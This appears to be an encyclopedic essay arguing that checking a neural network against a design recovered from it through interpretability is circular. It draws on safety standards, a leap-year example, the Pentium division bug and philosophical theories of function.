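# Circularity in verifying an AI model against a design recovered from it

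## Verification, specification and recovered design

In engineering, verification means checking a system against a written statement of what it has to do. That statement normally exists before the check starts, because somebody had to decide what to build. The developers of an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, decide what they want from it, but training produces its inner workings, and no designer ever wrote those down. One proposed remedy is to study the finished network, write down how it works, and verify the network against that account. Whether this counts as verification depends on what verification requires.

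### Verification and validation

Electropedia's *verification* (2024), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the term as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". The evidence may come from an inspection, an alternative calculation or a review of documents. Electropedia's *validation* (2024) uses nearly the same wording, but the requirements are those "for a specific intended use or application". According to notes to the two entries, verification gives confidence that engineers built the system correctly, while validation gives confidence that they built the correct system. Both definitions come from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, a quality-management vocabulary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) replaced that edition with a new one in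 May 2026.

JCGM's *validation*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, defines validation as verification in which the specified requirements "are adequate for an intended use". Verification alone takes the requirements as given, so a system can meet every one of them and still be useless if the requirements are bad.

*The Philosophy of Computer Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a phone app that blocks nuisance calls. Customers want call centres to stop calling them. The developers turn that wish into something they can build: keep a blacklist of call-centre numbers, update it every so many days, and block any incoming call from a number on the list. To verify the app, a tester calls from a listed number and an unlisted one, and checks that the app blocks only the listed one. Even if the app passes every time, its owner may still get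 ten sales calls a week, because the call centres change their numbers faster than the list changes. The app has then passed verification but failed validation. The fault is in the blacklist rule, so further testing against that rule won't expose it.

The rule is a specification, not just a description of the app. In the philosopher Raymond Turner's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, a statement becomes a specification when it is "given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". So if the app and the rule disagree, the app is wrong. The implementation is whatever has to comply with the rule, here the code and the phone that runs it.

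### From hazard to test

Safety standards extend this comparison into a chain of comparisons. The most general standard is IEC 61508, which covers electronic systems that perform safety functions in any industry. Its second edition, IEC (2010), is meant largely as a base from which committees develop standards for particular sectors. Road vehicles have ISO 26262, which Volpe, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, describes as an adaptation of IEC 61508. Voting on a third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date. The contents list of the committee draft, IEC (2025), runs from hazard and risk analysis through safety requirements and their allocation to particular systems, then to realisation and overall safety validation.

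*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how practitioners follow much the same sequence, with an aircraft autopilot as the running example. The table simplifies that account and adds a separate row for testing.

| Step | What engineers produce | What they check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A list of circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command | The environment (weather, sensors, crew) and the autopilot's intended functions, by skilled judgement |
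| Safety requirements | Limits on behaviour and on failure rates, such as a rule that no single fault may bring about a catastrophe | The hazard list: the requirements must remove or reduce every hazard on it |
| Design | An account of how the autopilot is to work | The safety requirements |
| Implementation | Code and hardware | The design and, through it, the safety requirements |
| Test | A record of what the implementation did on chosen inputs | The result that the requirement or the design calls for |

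Requirements describe what the system should do, and the design describes how. Bloomfield and Rushby call the design the "system specification". Engineers first check the design against the safety requirements, and once it passes, they check the code against the design. A mismatch then counts as a fault in the code because the design has already been checked against the requirements.

Under the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, as summarised in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often drivers are exposed to it and how well they could control it. The rating determines an integrity level, which sets how rigorous the later checks must be and how independent the checkers must be. For software, the manufacturer has to write safety requirements, verify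 each unit of code, verify the units together, and then test the software embedded in its hardware.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the methods used are quite elementary, mostly code review, static analysis (examining code without running it) and testing. They trace all the failures to requirements validation or to the steps that feed it. Their example is MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737, which led to two fatal crashes because nobody had dealt properly with the hazard of a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor. They give no tally of accidents, so the claim rests on their long experience in the field. If it is even roughly right, industry knows how to check a system against written requirements, though slowly and at great expense, and the dangerous errors are in the requirements themselves.

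### How a trained network departs from the chain

A neural network consists of many simple, connected units called neurons. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron's output affects the next. When an input arrives, every neuron combines the weighted numbers it receives and outputs a number called its activation. In ordinary use, the activations change with every input while the weights stay fixed.

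People choose a neural network's architecture (the number and arrangement of its neurons), its training data and its training objective, a formula that scores the network's outputs. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the score. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody picks them individually or decides in advance what any particular neuron will do. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports the common view of networks as programs that emerge from data "without direct human guidance on how to perform the computation".

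None of this prevents people from writing requirements for a network. The oldest benchmark in neural-network verification, ACAS Xu, concerns a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. It takes five measurements of an intruding aircraft relative to one's own (distance, angles and speeds) and gives one of five advisories: a strong or weak turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties for it. One of them rules out the advisory "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Verification tools handle such properties in a standard form:

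for every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(f(x)) is true

Here f is the network, P is a condition on the inputs (intruder ahead and approaching) and Q is a condition on the outputs (some advisory other than "clear of conflict"). The tool searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, or concludes that none exists. Anyone who knows about aircraft could have written the property without seeing the network's weights. The property is therefore an independent specification, meaning that its content does not derive from the system under test and it need not share that system's errors.

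However, the property does not specify how the network arrives at its advice. In the table's terms, ACAS Xu has requirements and an implementation, with no design in between. This matters because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, showing that an implementation meets its specification depends largely on understanding how the implementation works in every circumstance. For learned behaviour, that is seldom feasible. A tool can sometimes verify a property without this understanding if the network is small and the property simple, as in ACAS Xu. General-purpose models are larger, and the properties to be verified are more complex. Their developers also do not know all the places where customers will use them, so the earlier rows of the table, from the environment to the safety requirements, are difficult to fill in as well.

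Standards bodies have begun to address AI. ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on building safety arguments for AI components, and Salako and Muhammad describe it as tailoring and extending the road-vehicle standards for those components. The third edition of IEC 61508, IEC (2026), adds a clarification on AI to its scope.

### Reverse engineering and mechanistic interpretability

Reverse engineering means figuring out how a finished product works by taking it apart or observing it, and writing down the result. A programmer might do this with a compiled program when the readable source code is lost and only the machine instructions remain. The result is a recovered design, as opposed to an intended design, which gets its authority from something other than inspecting the product.

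Mechanistic interpretability attempts to do the same for neural networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms", and cites the researcher Chris Olah's comparison with a compiled program. The basic unit of the translation is the feature, a property of the input, such as a curve in an image, that a pattern of activations encodes. Features linked by weights form a circuit. Formally, if the network is a graph G = (V, E), with neurons V and weighted connections E, a circuit is a smaller graph inside it that performs a particular task. A circuit that detects curves, for instance, can feed neurons that respond to more complex shapes. Researchers look for circuits by watching activations, or by altering part of the network and seeing how the output changes. The work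 is slow partly because a single neuron often encodes several unrelated features.

Most of this research recovers only parts of a network's design. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that locating a feature or tracing a circuit falls short of understanding the whole network. Analysts therefore usually have a recovered mechanism, the explanation of one behaviour, and a full recovered design remains an aim.

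A trained network also differs from a compiled program in that it has no original source code recording what a programmer intended. An analyst who reconstructs a compiled program's source code can check the reconstruction against the original if it is found. No such check is possible for a trained network, and calling its design "recovered" is slightly inaccurate because nobody had an account of the mechanism before.

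### The proposal

The proposal is to fill the table's empty row with the recovered account. Analysts recover the mechanism behind some behaviour and state it exactly. The developer then treats this statement as the missing design document, and engineers verify the network against it.

Suppose analysts examine a collision-avoidance network and find a circuit that estimates the time left before a collision from distance and closing speed. Whenever the estimate drops below 25 seconds, the network advises a strong turn. The analysts write this down as a rule, and the developer files the rule as the design. A verification tool then searches the entire range of inputs for a case where the network breaks the rule.

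A recovered rule is useful for verification because an engineer can read it and dispute it, which is hardly possible with a list of weights. The rule is also exact enough for a tool to check, whereas much of what people want from a general-purpose model is not. It would supply at least part of the understanding on which verification ordinarily depends. If the developer later retrains the network, they can compare the new version with the same rule, and any departure from it is worth knowing about.

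Engineers already sometimes write requirements for existing code, and aviation authorities have rules for when they may do so. The model specifications that AI developers publish do not provide a design to verify a model against, since they mostly describe the behaviour a developer wants without specifying the mechanism that should produce it.

The analysts took the figure of 25 seconds from the network itself, so if the network has the wrong figure, the document does too. This leaves two questions. First, can a recovered mechanism serve as a specification at all, and if it can, on what basis could we judge the network wrong by it? Second, even if the analysts had described the mechanism perfectly, what would an independent intended design still have to contain before anyone could say that the network works as it should?

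## Why checking a system against its own recovered design is circular

Suppose analysts describe a system perfectly and engineers then check the system against that description. The system will pass, because the analysts revised the description until it matched the system. Passing shows that the description is accurate, but it is less clear whether it also shows anything about how well the system works.

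### The argument

Let M be the system, R the procedure that recovers a design from it, and R(M) the resulting description. Let S be the real requirement, what M ought to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. In the collision-avoidance example, M is the network, R(M) is the rule about 25 seconds, and S includes whatever warning time pilots actually need.

1. R describes M as it is. If M has a fault, an exact description of M includes the fault.
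2. R therefore succeeds to the extent that R(M) matches M.
3. Checking M against R(M) measures this same match, so the check is a test of R.
4. If the check finds a mismatch, the first thing to correct is the description.
5. If R has succeeded, M passes the check whether or not M meets S.
6. A result that is equally likely whether or not M meets S is no evidence either way.

A sound system and a faulty one both pass a check against R(M), so a pass gives no reason to be more confident that M meets S. This does not imply that M is faulty.

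### A leap-year program

A program might call a year a leap year whenever it is divisible by 4. An analyst who has never seen the source code runs the program on a large number of years and writes down the same rule. The rule matches the program in every year, so the recovery is perfect.

Whether the program is correct depends on the calendar. The Gregorian calendar, now in general civil use, skips the leap day in century years not divisible by 400. The older Julian calendar has no such exception.

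| Year | Program | Recovered rule | Gregorian calendar | Julian calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | common | common | common | common |
| 2024 | leap | leap | leap | leap |
| 2100 | leap | leap | common | leap |
| 2400 | leap | leap | leap | leap |
| Leap years from 2001 to 2400 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

The program gets 3 years in every 400 wrong under the Gregorian calendar, but none under the Julian calendar. A payroll system that used it would be a day off in March 2100. It would be the right program for an archive of Russian documents from 1900, because Russia still used the Julian calendar and had a 29 February that year.

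Nothing in the program shows which calendar its author had in mind, since the calculation is the same whichever one was intended. A comment or a function name such as "julian_leap" would show this, but only because someone had recorded the program's purpose in the file. Checking the program against the recovered rule gives 400 matches out of 400, but an engineer still can't tell from this whether the program is always right or is wrong three times in four centuries.

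### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Express an engineer's confidence that M meets S as odds, the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't. A pass multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(pass | M meets S) / P(pass | M does not meet S)

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

Suppose the customer uses the Gregorian calendar, and the engineer is 70% confident that her program follows the full Gregorian rule rather than the divisible-by-4 rule. The analyst recovers the program's rule exactly, whichever it is, so the program is certain to pass a check against the recovered rule. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the engineer is still 70% confident after the pass. Extending the check from 400 years to four million makes no difference, since every additional match was also certain under either rule.

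Now suppose she ignores the recovered rule and tests the program on 100 randomly chosen years, using a printed Gregorian calendar. The correct program is certain to pass. The divisible-by-4 program passes only if the sample includes none of the years it gets wrong, which has a probability of (397/400)^100, or about 0.47. The likelihood ratio is about 2.1, so her confidence rises to 83%. If she tests every year of a 400-year cycle, the faulty program cannot pass, so a pass settles the question. She learns more about the program from even the small random test than from an exhaustive check against the recovered rule.

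She could also read the recovered rule and notice that it lacks the exception for century years. But she would then be finding the error by comparing R(M) with S, the calendar's actual rule. Checking M against R(M) only assures her that the recovered rule accurately describes the program.

The likelihood ratio can be 1 even if R is imperfect. If R yields a matching description for 90% of sound systems and 90% of faulty ones, the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1. A pass carries information about S only if R's chance of success depends on whether M is faulty.

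### How well the premises hold up

People want a recovered design to do more than match the system. *Adequate Reverse Engineering*, an early attempt by Rugaber, Shikano and Stirewalt to set standards for such work, proposed two criteria. A description is complete if a code generator can turn it back into a program that gives the same results as the original on a set of tests. It is accurate if it explains the program in terms of an outside model of the program's subject matter.

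They tested the criteria on ZBRENT, a numerical program that finds where a function equals zero. They built the outside model from numerical analysis textbooks, restated the program's C code in a formal language, and generated a new program from the restatement. *Reverse Reverse-Engineering*, another version of the paper, reports that the original had 52 executable statements and the regenerated program had 445, so completeness concerns behaviour and not the form of the code.

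Completeness measures fidelity to the program, so an exact description of a faulty ZBRENT would be complete even though it included the fault. Accuracy does involve an outside standard, the textbooks, but Rugaber and colleagues used them to judge the description. They repeatedly reworked the description to connect each piece of code with a textbook concept, and allowed a change only if the description could still regenerate an equivalent program. They did not change ZBRENT. They could have used the same textbooks to check whether ZBRENT finds roots correctly, which would have been a check against S.

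Whether a mismatch counts against the program or against its description depends on the description's status. *Computational Intention* (Turner, 2020) distinguishes a specification from a theory of a program. When the program departs from a theory, people revise the theory. A newly recovered design is a theory in this sense. If someone in charge later declared it a specification, a mismatch would count against the program, but the declaration would not make "divisible by 4" any more suitable for a payroll system.

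#### Recovery that draws on outside information

The argument also assumes that R draws only on M. In practice, recovery often draws on other sources too, and research on software testing gives some idea of how much this helps. Every test needs an oracle, a way to decide whether an observed output is right. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) explain in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* that older test generators such as EvoSuite assume the code is correct and record its actual behaviour as the expected result. Such tests help catch later accidental changes, but the current code passes them automatically.

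Language models have more evidence to use, because they can read names and comments and have seen a great deal of similar code. Konstantinou and colleagues tried four models on code from 24 Java repositories and found that the models still mostly captured what the code did rather than what its developers had intended. However, the models performed up to 15.4% better when the tests used meaningful names written by developers, which provide a little evidence about S, instead of names generated by EvoSuite.

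Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied tests that a language model wrote from faulty code. They planted small faults in 145 past changes to the open-source projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only the faults that the project's own tests had missed. The model wrote tests for each faulty version without seeing the correct one, and the researchers ran every test on both. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. In one SciPy example, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error, and the model wrote a test that requires that error.

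Existing generators normally keep a test only if the current code passes it. That rule would have discarded every test that exposed a fault. Of the tests it would have kept, 11% for Qiskit, 21% for SciPy and 29% for pandas would fail once someone fixed the code. Under this rule, faulty code and correct code are both certain to pass, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

Without the rule, a few tests find faults. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) similarly reports that an average of 2.98% of the tests models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the fixed version. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that models find far more bugs with tests they derive from the bug-free code. The premise that R draws only on M is therefore slightly too strong for tools like these. A pass may be weak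 evidence of correctness, based on whatever information the tool had besides the code's behaviour.

#### Descriptions simpler than the system

Analysts nearly always want a description simpler than the system, and a simpler description usually won't fit everywhere. One response is to limit the claim. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), for example, verifies a circuit that closes quotation marks, but only on a declared set of 1,280 prompts. Outside such limits, mismatches will turn up even when the analysts have done good work, and some may be faults in M.

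Suppose a program implements the full Gregorian leap-year rule, and an analyst looks only at its output for the years 1901 to 2099. Every year divisible by 4 in that period is a leap year, so the analyst writes the rule as "divisible by 4". In 2100 the program and the rule disagree, and the program is right. Suppose a second program is correct except that a typing error makes it treat 2028 as a common year. The analyst ignores this oddity and writes the same rule, so the program's error in 2028 also appears as a disagreement with the rule. An engineer who trusted the rule would fix the second program but introduce an error into the first. Both exceptions deserve investigation, which may well expose the typing error, but the engineer needs a calendar to know which exception to remove.

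Imperfect descriptions can also move the likelihood ratio away from 1. Faults often make a system less regular, and when they do, faulty systems fit their simple descriptions less often than sound ones. If 90% of sound systems and 75% of faulty ones pass the check, the ratio is 1.2, and a pass raises an engineer's confidence that the system is sound from 70% to 74%.

But the effect can go the other way. For a customer who wants the Gregorian calendar, the divisible-by-4 program is faulty because it is too regular. An analyst who prefers short rules will describe that program perfectly and the correct one slightly wrongly, so a pass is evidence of a fault. To interpret the result, the engineer would have to know beforehand what sort of fault to expect, and she can't learn that by comparing M with R(M).

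### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, gave wrong answers to certain divisions. Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed this in October 1994. In December Intel agreed to replace all the faulty chips, at a cost of $475 million.

The Pentium divides in base 4 and works out one digit of the quotient at a time, much as in long division at school. At each step it has a remainder p and a divisor d. It picks a digit q from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and computes the next remainder:

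next p = 4(p − qd)

To pick the digit quickly, the chip cuts p and d down to a few bits and looks up q in a table of 2,048 cells. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, explains what the table has to achieve. Since no digit is larger than 2, all the digits still to come can account for a remainder of at most

2d(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = (8/3)d

If the remainder exceeds this limit, no choice of later digits can produce the right quotient. Suppose p is just under (8/3)d. With q = 2, the next remainder is just under 4(8/3 − 2)d = (8/3)d, so the division can continue. With q = 0, the next remainder is about 10d, and the answer will be wrong. Cells that the chip may read when p is near the upper limit must therefore contain 2. In the faulty Pentiums, some of these cells contained 0.

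Edelman and others writing at the time reported five bad cells. Thirty years after the bug became public, Ken Shirriff examined the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the table from the pattern of transistors. He counted 16 cells that contained 0 where the division method calls for 2 (*Intel's $475 million error*, 2024). The two counts are compatible because only five of the 16 cells ever cause an error.

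The Pentium never reaches the other 11 missing cells because of arbitrary choices elsewhere in the table. Where two digits were both acceptable, Intel favoured the higher one, which tends to pull the remainder away from the edge where the missing cells are. The five harmful cells are reachable only because a shortcut in the chip's addition circuit sometimes makes the chip read one cell too low. Only about one in nine billion random divisions goes wrong.

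Shirriff could not have known from the table's contents alone that anything was missing. Large areas at the top and bottom also contain 0, which is harmless because no valid remainder leads there. Edelman points out that in some other cells, either of two digits is correct. A harmful 0 looks the same as a harmless one in the recovered table. Telling them apart requires the limit of (8/3)d, adjusted for the size of the cells, and that limit comes from the mathematics of the division method.

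Looking for irregularities would not reliably have found the errors either. Shirriff found that the edge of the faulty region consistently follows a sloping line, but the wrong one. Intel had lowered the boundary by 1/8 to allow for the addition shortcut, which is right for some of the table's boundaries but not this one. If the lower line had been the correct limit, the table would have been entirely correct. An analyst who recovered the rule behind the table's edge would have recovered Intel's mistake, and the chip would have passed a check against that rule.

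Intel repaired the chip by putting 2 in all the unused cells, which removed the jagged edge and made the circuit about a third smaller. The old and new tables therefore differ in many cells where the old value had never caused an error, so comparing them would not have singled out the 16 cells.

Tim Coe, a chip designer, had already recovered much of the divider's design in November 1994 without owning a Pentium. He started from a list of 23 numbers whose reciprocals the chip got wrong. As Coe recounts in *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, his model predicted that 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 would fail. He drove to a computer shop, did the division on a Pentium there, multiplied the answer by the divisor, and got a number off by 256.

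Two numbers on the list did not fit Coe's first model, so he extended the model to cover them. He was treating it as a theory of the chip, and it was a good theory because it predicted the chip's wrong answers. Agreement between the chip and the model therefore did not show that the chip worked correctly. Coe knew the answers were wrong because multiplying a quotient by its divisor should give back the original number, a rule that does not depend on the Pentium.

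### Three problems called circularity

Researchers use the word "circular" for several different mistakes, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In neuroscience, circularity often means choosing what to analyse and then testing it on the same data. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this "double dipping". They demonstrated the problem with brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and made one of two judgements about them. The researchers used all the data to select the voxels (small cubes of the scanned volume) that seemed to respond to the experiment, before dividing the data into a training half and a test half. A simple classifier using the activity in those voxels appeared to identify both the kind of object and the kind of judgement with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

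The same analysis did equally well on random numbers. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected the voxels with independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy fell to chance for the judgement and to about 75% for the kind of object, which was still significant. So part of the original finding was real and part came from the selection. The mistake was common. Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 42% contained at least one such analysis, though Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think the main claims of all those papers were wrong.

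Testing on held-out data, which played no part in the selection, avoids double dipping. This also works for neural networks. If researchers choose a circuit because it accounts for a network's behaviour on 200 prompts, its fidelity score on those prompts will be inflated, and a fresh set of prompts will give a fairer score.

Held-out data does not help when the standard comes from the system being judged. Suppose the leap-year analyst derives the rule from the years 1901 to 2000 and tests it on the years 2001 to 2400. The rule matches the program in all 400 held-out years, but the program is still wrong in 2100, 2200 and 2300 for a customer who uses the Gregorian calendar. The held-out data shows that the rule generalises, but its outputs come from the same program and contain the same error.

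Continued development rarely corrects such tests either. Charoosaei and colleagues followed tests that asserted a planted fault through as many as 49 later changes to the software. By the end of the recorded history, 83% to 91% of those tests still accepted the fault and would have failed on a repaired version. Most of the rest dropped out because developers had rewritten the relevant code for other reasons. Removing this sort of circularity requires a different source for the right answer, such as a calendar or the requirement that quotient times divisor gives back the original number.

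Two sources that look separate can also share an error. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), language models wrote programs and then tests for them. Faults in the code reappeared in the tests, so the tests matched the code even though both were wrong. Charoosaei and colleagues cite a drop in fault detection from 25% to about 14% when models generate tests from faulty code.

The Pentium division bug is a hardware example. The chip contained a circuit that read the whole division table and condensed it into a checksum, a short number that would almost certainly change if any cell changed. This was a good test for manufacturing defects, but it could not detect the division bug because, in Shirriff's words, "the intended values were wrong". The table on the chip and the expected checksum reflected the same faulty values.

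Whether comparing two sources exposes an error can depend on whether the error arose before or after their histories split. Intel said of the Pentium division bug that engineers had generated a correct table, and a script then omitted some entries while transferring it to the chip design. If so, comparing the chip with the generated table would have exposed the gaps. Shirriff believes the generated table was already wrong, because the missing entries fit a mathematical mistake rather than a copying error. If he is right, the same comparison would have found no discrepancy.

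Shared errors limit how much a pass can raise the odds that M meets S. Let c be the probability that, if M is faulty, the supposedly separate source has the same fault. M passes whenever the fault is shared, so P(pass | M does not meet S) is at least c, and the likelihood ratio is at most 1/c. A pass can therefore multiply the odds by at most ten if c is one tenth, and by at most two if c is one half. When the source is an exact description of M, c is 1, and a pass cannot raise the odds.

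Adding test cases does not lower c if they come from the same two sources. Engineers need a source with a different origin, and even then two teams working separately may misread a requirement in the same way.

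## What turns a description into a specification

A description recovered from a system has no authority over that system at first, so if the two disagree, the analyst corrects the description. But a company can give the same description, unchanged, to programmers and tell them to build a new system that conforms to it. If the new system disagrees with the description, the programmers have made a mistake.

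### One formula in two roles

Turner explains the difference with the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. His definition amounts to this:

Gcd(x, y, z) holds when z divides x, z divides y, and no number larger than z divides both

Taken alone, the formula describes a relationship among three numbers and has nothing to do with computers. Turner sets a short program beside it. The program divides x by y and keeps the remainder r. As long as r is not zero, it replaces x with y and y with r, and divides again. When r reaches zero, it writes y. Given 48 and 18, it gets the remainders 12, 6 and 0, and writes 6. The program agrees with the formula under this condition:

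for all x, y and z: if the program outputs z for x and y, then Gcd(x, y, z)

A programmer who set out to compute greatest common divisors would use the formula as a specification. Turner also imagines someone who finds the program on a piece of paper, written in a language she doesn't know. She finds a way to run it, tries some inputs, and guesses that it computes the greatest common divisor. For her the formula is a theory of the program, though she tests the same condition as the programmer.

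Suppose someone miscopies the last instruction, so the program writes r instead of y. Since the program stops only when r is zero, it now writes 0 for every pair of numbers. The programmer will change the r back to a y, while the woman with the piece of paper will cross out her guess and write "always outputs 0". Turner calls this difference the direction of governance. It depends on what people are prepared to change, which neither the formula nor the program determines.

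People revise specifications too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions clients who change their minds, and devices that turn out to be too expensive or physically impossible. But these reasons differ from a finished product simply not matching its specification. In an example the encyclopedia quotes from Turner's earlier work, a customer whose computer fails to meet its specification expects one that does, and would not accept a revised specification instead.

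A specification normally comes first, but it does not have to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a description of a device's function supplies a criterion of correctness just as well as a specification written in advance. Analysts can therefore write down a mechanism after training without disqualifying it as a specification.

Calling a description a "specification" doesn't reliably show whether the system must match the description or the description must match the system. Partridge and Galton (1995), in *The Specification of 'Specification'*, found no generally agreed meaning for the word. In model checking, a method that searches through the states a program can reach, engineers use "property specification" for the behaviour they require and "system specification" for a model of the program they already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a system specification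 as a hypothesis about the program, so in Turner's terms it is a theory. A recovered mechanism could easily be called a specification too, without anyone having decided that the network must match it.

### Malfunction and the designer's intention

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in 1982 that whether a machine malfunctions depends on the program its designer intended and "is not a property of the machine itself as a physical object" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If wires melt or gears slip, the machine may give an answer that most people would call wrong. But if the designer meant to exploit the melting wires, the machine is working perfectly.

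Kripke's example is an invented operation, "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. A calculator that shows 5 for 68 + 57 has malfunctioned if its designer meant addition, but not if the designer meant quus. An analyst could trace every wire and recover the exact rule the calculator follows without learning which operation the designer meant.

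Kripke went on to doubt whether anything in a person's mind determines that she meant addition and not quus. This is a problem for anyone who wants to ground functions in intentions, but it applies to every rule, including one recovered from a machine. Engineers can usually set the doubt aside, because they can ask the designer what 68 + 57 should be or look it up in a requirements document. Nobody intended the particular mechanism of a trained network, so there is nobody to ask about it, although the developers can still say what they wanted the network to achieve.

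### What gives a part its function

Philosophers disagree about where functions come from, and their answers differ most when something goes wrong.

Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to the capacities of the system containing it. The heart's function is to pump blood because its pumping explains how blood circulates. Researchers who switch off a circuit in a neural network and note which ability suffers are looking for a function of this kind. Such functions help explain how a system works, but they give little basis for calling anything it does an error. Buda and Primiero (2023), in *A Pragmatic Theory of Computational Artefacts*, consider a pocket calculator that shows 5 whenever someone enters 2 + 2. If its physical capacities alone determine its function, then showing 5 is part of that function. Peter Kroes objected more generally in 2010 that,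 on this view, an artefact that cannot do what people made it for never had that function.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander instead explain function by history. A heart is for pumping because earlier hearts pumped, and their owners survived to reproduce. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function, so it can malfunction. A third group, including Peter McLaughlin and John Searle, holds that an artefact gets its function from its makers' or users' purposes. Kroes objects to this view too, because if functions exist only in people's heads, it is unclear how they relate to the physical object.

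The table applies the three views to the calculator and to the collision-avoidance network that advises a strong turn at 25 seconds. It assumes that pilots need 35 seconds.

| View | What fixes the function | Calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 2 | Network that warns at 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal role (Cummins) | What the part now contributes to the whole | No malfunction | No malfunction |
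| History (Millikan, Neander) | The effect that explains why the part exists | Malfunction, if people copied earlier models because they added correctly | Depends on what training rewarded |
| Purpose (McLaughlin, Searle) | What makers or users want it for | Malfunction, if they want it for adding | Malfunction, if they want it to warn pilots in time |

Recovering a mechanism by tracing causes therefore establishes its function only in Cummins's sense, which sets no standard that the network could fail to meet. The other two views can set one, but applying them requires facts about the network's past or about people.

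#### Software that cannot break

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) goes further and argues that software, strictly speaking, hardly malfunctions. The paper distinguishes dysfunction from misfunction. An individual item dysfunctions when it does its job less well than one can justifiably expect of its type, as a starter motor with missing teeth does. An item misfunctions when it does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats.

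One copy of a program can't be worse at its job than another copy, unless the hardware is at fault. In 2008 a patch for the online game EVE Online included a file named boot.ini, the same name as the operating system's start-up file, and several thousand computers would not start. Floridi and colleagues call this a design error rather than a malfunction of the copies, since there was no normal copy of the patch to compare them with. They would likewise say that if a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes a program that adds them, a copy that adds correctly is working properly and the mistake is the programmer's.

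Copies of a neural network have identical weights, so the same reasoning applies to them. Floridi and colleagues conclude that a copy always satisfies its design, so checking it against its own recovered design is bound to succeed. To find fault with the design, they compare it with a functional specification. They allow that a type of software can misfunction in a loose sense, as when a word processor restarts during a routine operation, but only by comparison with another possible product that meets the same higher-level requirements. Both comparisons rely on a statement of what people wanted, either the functional specification or the higher-level requirements.

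Malware shows how awkward it is to judge software without a standard separate from its current design. In *Design, Malfunction, Validity*, a review of a book by Turner, Primiero argues that software altered by malware complies with its altered design, so technically it isn't malfunctioning. Primiero regards this as a problem for the theory. The owner of the infected computer can still say that something is wrong, because she can appeal to the original design or at least to her own purposes.

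#### Programs without purposes

In *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, William Rapaport (2019) disputes the assumption that a program needs a purpose. He distinguishes between programs of the form "in order to accomplish goal G, do A" and those that simply say "do A". A string of arbitrary arithmetic steps is still a program. A program written to compute one function may compute another, and it is still a good algorithm for the function it does compute. Rapaport recalls following an assistant's instructions for a spreadsheet, clicking on one cell after another, without knowing that he was adding two numbers.

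Rapaport is probably right that a program need not include its goal. Analysts can likewise describe a network's mechanism fully as "do A" without stating its goal. Verification, though, means checking whether A is the right thing to do. When the goal is left out, even a careful reading of the program won't always reveal it. Rapaport accepts that it may be impossible, perhaps even logically impossible, to determine which function a faulty program was meant to compute.

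### Training as a source of function

A defender of recovered designs can reasonably reply that a specification doesn't need a designer. Nobody designed the heart, yet biologists can say when one is failing. Training, like natural selection, keeps what works. If a network contains a circuit that estimates time to collision, the circuit is there because weights that produced it scored better than nearby alternatives. On Millikan's view, this history gives the circuit a function, and the circuit malfunctions whenever it fails to do what training selected it to do. The standard therefore comes from the circuit's training history, not its present behaviour.

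The evidence is also better than in biology, because the developer may still have the training data, the formula that scored the outputs, and saved copies of the network from different stages of training. Researchers could disable the circuit in an early copy and measure how much the score drops. The comparison with evolution is imperfect, since training usually adjusts one network step by step instead of choosing among many competing ones, and some structures may survive only because nothing removed them. But researchers can at least test a historical claim about a particular circuit.

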